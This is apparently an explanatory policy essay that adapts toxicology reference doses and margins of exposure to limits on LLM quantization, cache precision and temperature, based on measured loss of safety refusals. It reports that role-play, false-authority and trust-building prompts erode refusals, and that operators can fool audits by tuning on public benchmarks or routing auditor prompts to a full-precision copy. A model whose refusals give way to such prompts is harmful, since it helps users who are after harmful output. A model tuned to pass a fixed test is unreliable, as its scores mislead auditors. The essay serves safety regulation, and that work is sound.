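EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) describes the reference dose as an estimate, uncertain by a factor of about ten, of the daily dose that probably carries no appreciable risk over a lifetime, even for sensitive people. At that time, EPA calculated it from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) instead of the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose (BMDL).

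The standard factors are 10 each, for

- differences in sensitivity between people,
- the step from animals to people,
- the step from a short study to lifelong exposure, and
- starting from a dose that already did harm, when a study has no NOAEL.

Assessors can also apply a modifying factor of up to 10 for the quality and completeness of the evidence.

In a hypothetical EPA example, rats tolerate 5 mg/kg a day for 90 days. The first three factors multiply to 1,000, which the assessor lowers to 800 because the study used an unusually large 250 animals per group. The reference dose is therefore 5 / 800, or about 0.006 mg/kg a day. If the lowest dose tested had been 25 mg/kg a day, which did cause harm, the assessor would have divided that dose by 8,000 and got about 0.003 mg/kg a day.

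The factors of ten have a weak basis. The EPA concedes that the original choice looks "rather arbitrary", though it says later data gave some support. Chiu (2020) objects that toxicologists assume the factors are conservative but that it is "unclear by how much".

Multiplying the factors can make the limit more conservative than intended. Suppose a factor of 10 covers 95% of cases for each of two sources of uncertainty, the sources are independent and log-normal, and the typical case needs no correction. Covering 95% of cases for both together then takes a factor of 10^√2, or about 26, rather than the 100 that multiplying gives, because the two worst cases rarely coincide.

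### The Llama-3.1 limit in bits

The cautious end of the benchmark-dose interval for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.7 bits, which is a dose of 0.182 on the scale d = 1/(2^b − 1). The table shows the limits that different total factors would give.

| Total uncertainty factor | Limit on d | Limit in bits | Fewest whole bits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 5.8 | 6 |
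| 26 | 0.0070 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.0018 | 9.1 | 10 |

Starting from the central estimate of about 2.5 bits would give a limit of 5.6 bits with a factor of 10 and 8.9 bits with a factor of 100. With either starting point, the factor of 100 that toxicologists usually use would rule out an 8-bit cache, even though Llama-3.1 lost only 1 of its 484 refusals at that setting.

The division has to be done on d rather than on the number of bits. Fewer bits mean a coarser grid, so dividing 2.7 bits by 10 gives 0.27 bits, a coarser grid than the one that caused the harm. Multiplying by 10 gives 27 bits, more than the original model uses. Halving the number of bits also doesn't always change the step size by the same factor. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes each step 17 times as large, while going from 4 to 2 makes it only 5 times as large. Each division of d by 10 adds a little over 3 bits.

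How much protection a given factor provides depends on how steep the curve is. If risk is linear, a tenth of the benchmark dose carries about 1% extra risk instead of 10%. On the Weibull curve through Llama's 3-bit and 2-bit results, which has a steepness of 4.7, the same dose carries an extra risk of about 2 in a million. A factor of 10 is therefore far more than is needed for Llama-3.1 itself, provided the curve has the right shape. The main reason to use a factor is to cover what the test left out.

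The limit also depends on which harm is chosen. EPA bases the reference dose on the harm that appears at the lowest dose. For Llama-3.1, that is the refusal of safe prompts, which reaches 10% extra risk between 3 and 4 bits. A factor of 10 would then put the limit between 6.1 and 7.2 bits.

### Could data replace the tens?

Regulators can replace default factors when they have data on the specific chemical, according to FEMA, the US disaster agency. Some comparable data already exist for language models.

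| In toxicology | For a deployment setting | What the data suggest |
|---|---|---|
| From animals to people | From the tested model to others | 3 for most models, 11 to 46 for one |
| From average to sensitive people | From blunt requests to determined users | Roughly 1 to 6 |
| From short to lifelong exposure | From single replies to long use | About 1 in short tests, unknown for agents |
| Missing studies | Missing topics and languages | No usable estimate |

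The factor for untested models has the most evidence. Ten of the eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* had a net loss of less than 10% of their refusals at 4 bits, on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Dividing Llama's lower bound by 3 would therefore have protected all ten. The eleventh, Qwen-2.5-7B, probably passes a 10% loss between 8 and 6 bits, so it needs a factor between 11 and 46. A factor of 10 would have allowed 6 bits, where Qwen lost 5 of its 18 refusals in a small test.

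Eleven models are too few to show how often other models would fail. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, one failure in eleven at 4 bits would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 41%. None failed at 8 bits, but the true rate there could still be as high as 28%. Toxicologists can rarely test each person directly, but each new model can be tested, which removes the need for an allowance for differences between models.

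It is harder to set a limit that allows for users who deliberately try to get around refusals. When *Alignment Collapse* tested prompts that use role-play or false authority, Llama-3.1 lost 3 of about 13 refusals at 4 bits and none at 5. That would make the benchmark dose roughly 3 to 6 times smaller than on AdvBench, but 3 prompts are very few to base a factor on. The factor probably also differs between models, since in scripted conversations that built up trust before the harmful request, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals at 4 bits and Mistral-7B lost none.

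For temperature, the part of this factor that allows for repeated attempts can be calculated. In the two-token example, allowing for fifty attempts instead of one lowered the benchmark temperature by a factor of about 1.9. Many users would stop well before fifty, but a program can make fifty attempts in a minute.

Short tests look fairly reliable in the checks done so far. Doubling the reply length from 256 to 512 tokens changed none of 50 labels in *Alignment Collapse*. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changed the average flip rate of four models by less than 5 percentage points. But neither check tested anything like an agent that works for hours, and the long-context experiments found failures that short ones missed.

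A numerical safety factor is hardest to justify for untested topics. The paper suggests that refusals to reveal private information are especially fragile, because Qwen-2.5-72B lost 17.6% of them when quantized to 4 bits, compared with 5.3% of its other refusals. But at 3 bits it lost none of the privacy refusals, so the 4-bit result may just be churn. A factor of 10 for untested topics would be a guess, and it would be better to test them.

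### Margins instead of limits

Food regulators often calculate a margin of exposure instead of declaring a dose safe. The margin is the point of departure divided by the dose people receive. EFSA treats a margin of 10,000 or more as a low concern for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025, *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*). That number multiplies the usual factor of 100 by another 100, which accounts for differences in how people's cells handle damage and for the point of departure itself being a harmful dose.

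For a deployment setting, the operator knows the exposure exactly. Llama-3.1's margins follow from its lower bound of 0.182.

| Bits in the cache | Margin of exposure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 46 |

Requiring a margin of 10,000 would set the limit at 15.7 bits, which would effectively ban rounding the cache. Nobody has shown that rounding acts like DNA damage, so there is no reason to use that margin here.

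Margins are more useful for deciding what to test first. At 8 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B has a margin of at most about 4, compared with 46 for Llama-3.1, so an auditor with limited time should start with Qwen. Bennekou and colleagues stress that a margin does not measure risk directly, and that even a large one should not stop anyone from reducing exposure further.

Margins can also cover several settings at once. EFSA combines them as

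total margin = 1 / (1/margin 1 + 1/margin 2 + …)

An 8-bit cache with a margin of 46 and a temperature with a hypothetical margin of 5 would have a total margin of 4.5. The formula assumes dose addition, which may not apply here because precision and temperature may not act alike.

The size of the required margin is a political choice. According to *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, EU member states agreed on a combined margin of 100 for the most exposed 0.1% of people. Because deformities of the skull and face are severe, they also had assessors check a margin of 500. For language models, someone would similarly have to decide how large a margin to require for requests for weapons instructions and for requests for song lyrics.

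### A duty to do better than the limit

ALARA requires keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the limit. What is reasonable depends on social, technical, economic, practical and policy considerations, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*. Under a similar rule, an operator would have to adopt any inexpensive measure that preserves refusals, even at a setting already within the limit.

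Some measures clearly qualify, such as KIVI, the per-channel rounding method. It did not raise the flip rate for any of the eight models tested at 4 and 2 bits, and it slowed generation by less than 1%. An operator who rounds the cache without KIVI or an equivalent method would need a good reason.

Other repairs use more memory than reported. *Alignment Collapse* puts the extra memory for Phi-3.5-mini's recommended repair at 47%, but that figure is the share of layers kept at 16 bits (15 of 32). With the other 17 layers at 3 bits, the repaired cache averages 9.1 bits per number, about three times the memory of a plain 3-bit cache. It still lost 6.9% of refusals, while a plain 4-bit cache lost 4.8% and needs less than half the memory. The repair for Qwen-2.5-7B works better. It averages 4.9 bits and prevents nearly all the flips, although it needs about 21% extra memory, not the stated 7%.

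A repair can also make the problem worse. A system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that told the model to be safe lowered Mistral-7B's flip rate at 2 bits by 35 percentage points but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's by 10.5 points. A rule to "do what is reasonable" would therefore still require testing the repair.

Regulators have found ALARA hard to apply. EFSA moved away from it in 2005 because it gave no basis for deciding which chemicals to deal with first, according to Bennekou and colleagues. The NRC proposes to drop it for radiation and says its current standards are open to "selective or inconsistent enforcement". A short list of required measures, updated each year, would avoid most of this vagueness. But the list would go out of date quickly, and operators would have no reason to go beyond it.

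### Four kinds of rule

A regulator, or a company writing its own policy, could set one limit for all models, set a limit for each model and format, limit the measured harm regardless of the setting, or only require developers to publish the range of settings they tested. The table applies the first three options to real results, with a minimum of 8 bits as the single limit and a maximum flip rate of 10% as the limit on harm.

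| Model and cache | Refusals that flipped | One 8-bit minimum | Limit per model and format | Limit on measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 0.8% | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits, a grid for every 64 channels | 2.7% | Forbids | Allows, if someone tested this format | Allows |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 8-bit floating point (e5m2) | 30.3% | Allows | Forbids, if someone tested this format | Forbids |

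The single limit gets only the first row right. Anyone can understand it, and an inspector can check it without running any prompts. The EPA does something similar when it bases limits on the most sensitive species tested. But safe bit-widths differ so much between models that a limit strict enough for Qwen wastes memory on nearly all the others, and it still misses the floating-point format. A single limit on bits for weights has the same problem, because the rounding method mattered more than the number of bits.

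A limit for each model and format fits the evidence much better, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Eight weight formats, four cache formats, five temperatures and five context lengths already make 800 combinations, and a new version of the model may require starting again.

Quick screens can reduce the work. Kadadekar built one from changes in how a compressed model words its refusals, such as their length and how often they use the model's most common opening. The screen marked 23 of 45 compressed versions as low risk and flagged all 10 of the dangerous or nearly dangerous ones for full testing. Kadadekar set the screen's weights and cut-off using the same 45 versions, and with only 10 dangerous cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar says it needs recalibration for any other setup. The screen can help decide what to test first, but versions with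 low scores should still be tested. Kadadekar is similarly cautious about Q5_K_M, the five-bit format that none of the six models failed, calling it only a "conservative review floor".

A limit on measured harm covers repaired models, unusual formats and combinations of settings without having to list them. It also requires the operator to show that a change is safe. To show that a change raises the rate of unsafe replies by less than 1 percentage point, an operator would need about 1,860 paired prompts if 3% of labels change, or 6,190 if 10% do. These numbers assume that the true effect is zero and give an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level. As with any equivalence test, a study with too few prompts tends to fail even when the change is safe.

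The rule needs a baseline, though. Mistral-7B fulfils more than a third of AdvBench's requests at its original precision, so a cap of 10% unsafe replies would ban it even at that precision. A cap on the increase in risk over the original model avoids this, but it is lenient on developers whose original model is already unsafe. The judge and the prompt list also become part of the law, so their errors affect which settings are legal.

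Publishing the tested range is the mildest option. A developer would state the weight and cache formats, temperatures, sampling cut-offs, context lengths and acceptance rules it tested, with the harm measured at each. This would take little effort, and operators could see when a configuration is untested. But it wouldn't forbid any configuration, and a developer worried about liability could publish a very narrow range and leave the risk to everyone else. COT describes international guidance that benchmark-dose software should have publicly available source code, and it would be sensible to publish the test code here too.

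It seems best to combine a published range with a limit on measured harm for anyone who operates outside it. Operators inside the range would rely on the developer's tests, while those outside it would have to run their own, which takes hours for a typical open model. Bit limits would remain useful as defaults in serving software, where a mistake matters little because operators can override them with a tested configuration.

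### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

Quantization uses far less compute than that threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 calculations, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^23. Running 250,000 tokens of sample text through the model to choose how to round its weights takes about 4 × 10^15, some 60 million times less than the threshold. Changing the temperature or rounding the cache uses no training compute. A threshold based on compute makes sense for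 capabilities, which usually take a lot of training to add, but a model can stop refusing harmful requests after a change that uses almost none.

Rounding a model does not exempt its developer from the act either. The compute of a quantized version includes the compute spent on the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that later development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer's duties therefore seem to cover quantized copies that it releases itself. An unrelated company that makes an identical file does not become a provider through rounding alone.

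These provisions determine who is responsible but set no minimum precision or maximum temperature. The act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, without setting a numerical limit on any deployment setting. A regulator could still read this duty as requiring tests in the configurations customers use, which would be the easiest way to bring deployment settings under existing law.

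Some companies already restrict settings on their own services, as Anthropic does with temperature. Such restrictions can have purposes other than safety, but they show that a company can easily limit settings when it alone runs the model. vLLM, by contrast, offers the floating-point cache formats that weakened Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals.

### Who could enforce a limit?

How a limit can be set and enforced depends on who runs the model. A company that serves its own closed model controls the precision, the cache and the acceptance rule, and it can cap the temperature and the context length in software. When another company hosts an open model, it chooses these settings, often without telling its customers. A user who runs the model on a private computer controls all of them.

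An outside auditor cannot easily detect a setting that a service doesn't disclose. At temperature zero, rounding changes the text of many replies, so the auditor could compare the service's replies with those of a reference copy of the model. A mismatch would be weak evidence of rounding, though, because Larsen found that replies can also vary when nothing has changed. Measuring the harm is simpler, because the auditor only has to send prompts and label the replies.

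The auditor should test the running service rather than a simulation, because a simulation can understate the loss of refusals. In *Alignment Collapse*, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 1 of 19 refusals with 8-bit integer storage, whether simulated or genuine. With genuine 4-bit storage it lost all 19, somewhat worse than in the simulation. The floating-point formats did much more damage than one would have predicted from a simulated 8-bit cache.

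Operators can tune a model to pass any fixed test. AdvBench is public, so an operator could use its 520 requests as sample text when rounding the weights, or train the model on them, and pass without making the model any safer on other requests. A dishonest operator could also recognize the auditor's prompts and send them to a 16-bit copy of the model. Auditors can counter this with private prompts that they replace regularly and send from ordinary accounts. A large difference between scores on the public and private lists would then be evidence of tuning. However, outsiders can't check the private results, and changing the prompts makes scores from different years harder to compare.

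Limits are hardest to enforce on downloadable weights, because once the weights are public, anyone can round them to lower precision, and no regulator can inspect every computer. A minimum precision written into the licence would be just as hard to enforce. Enforcement is more practical through the websites that distribute compressed copies and the programs that run them. A website could require test results before it recommends a compressed version, and a program could warn users who pick an untested format. Developers could also publish well-tested 4-bit copies themselves, since most people will download a good official version rather than make their own.

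A limit on deployment settings protects against accidental loss of refusals, such as when an honest operator changes a setting to save memory and doesn't notice that the model has started helping with fraud. It would not stop someone who wants a model without refusals, because they can retrain an open model or remove its refusal direction. The limit's aim is therefore narrower than preventing misuse, but honest operators serve far more people than operators who remove refusals on purpose.

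Limits also cost money. Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers in its cache for every token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 13.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, 6.6 at 8 bits and 3.3 at 4 bits. A machine with 40 gigabytes free can hold twelve of these conversations at 4 bits but only six at 8 bits. An 8-bit minimum would halve the number of long conversations per machine, even though this model loses almost no refusals at 4 bits.

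Operators would look for other ways to save that memory. They might compress long contexts into short summaries, a method that badly weakened one Mistral model's refusals. A limit on cache bits would not cover this, so users could end up with a less safe system than one using the banned 4-bit cache.
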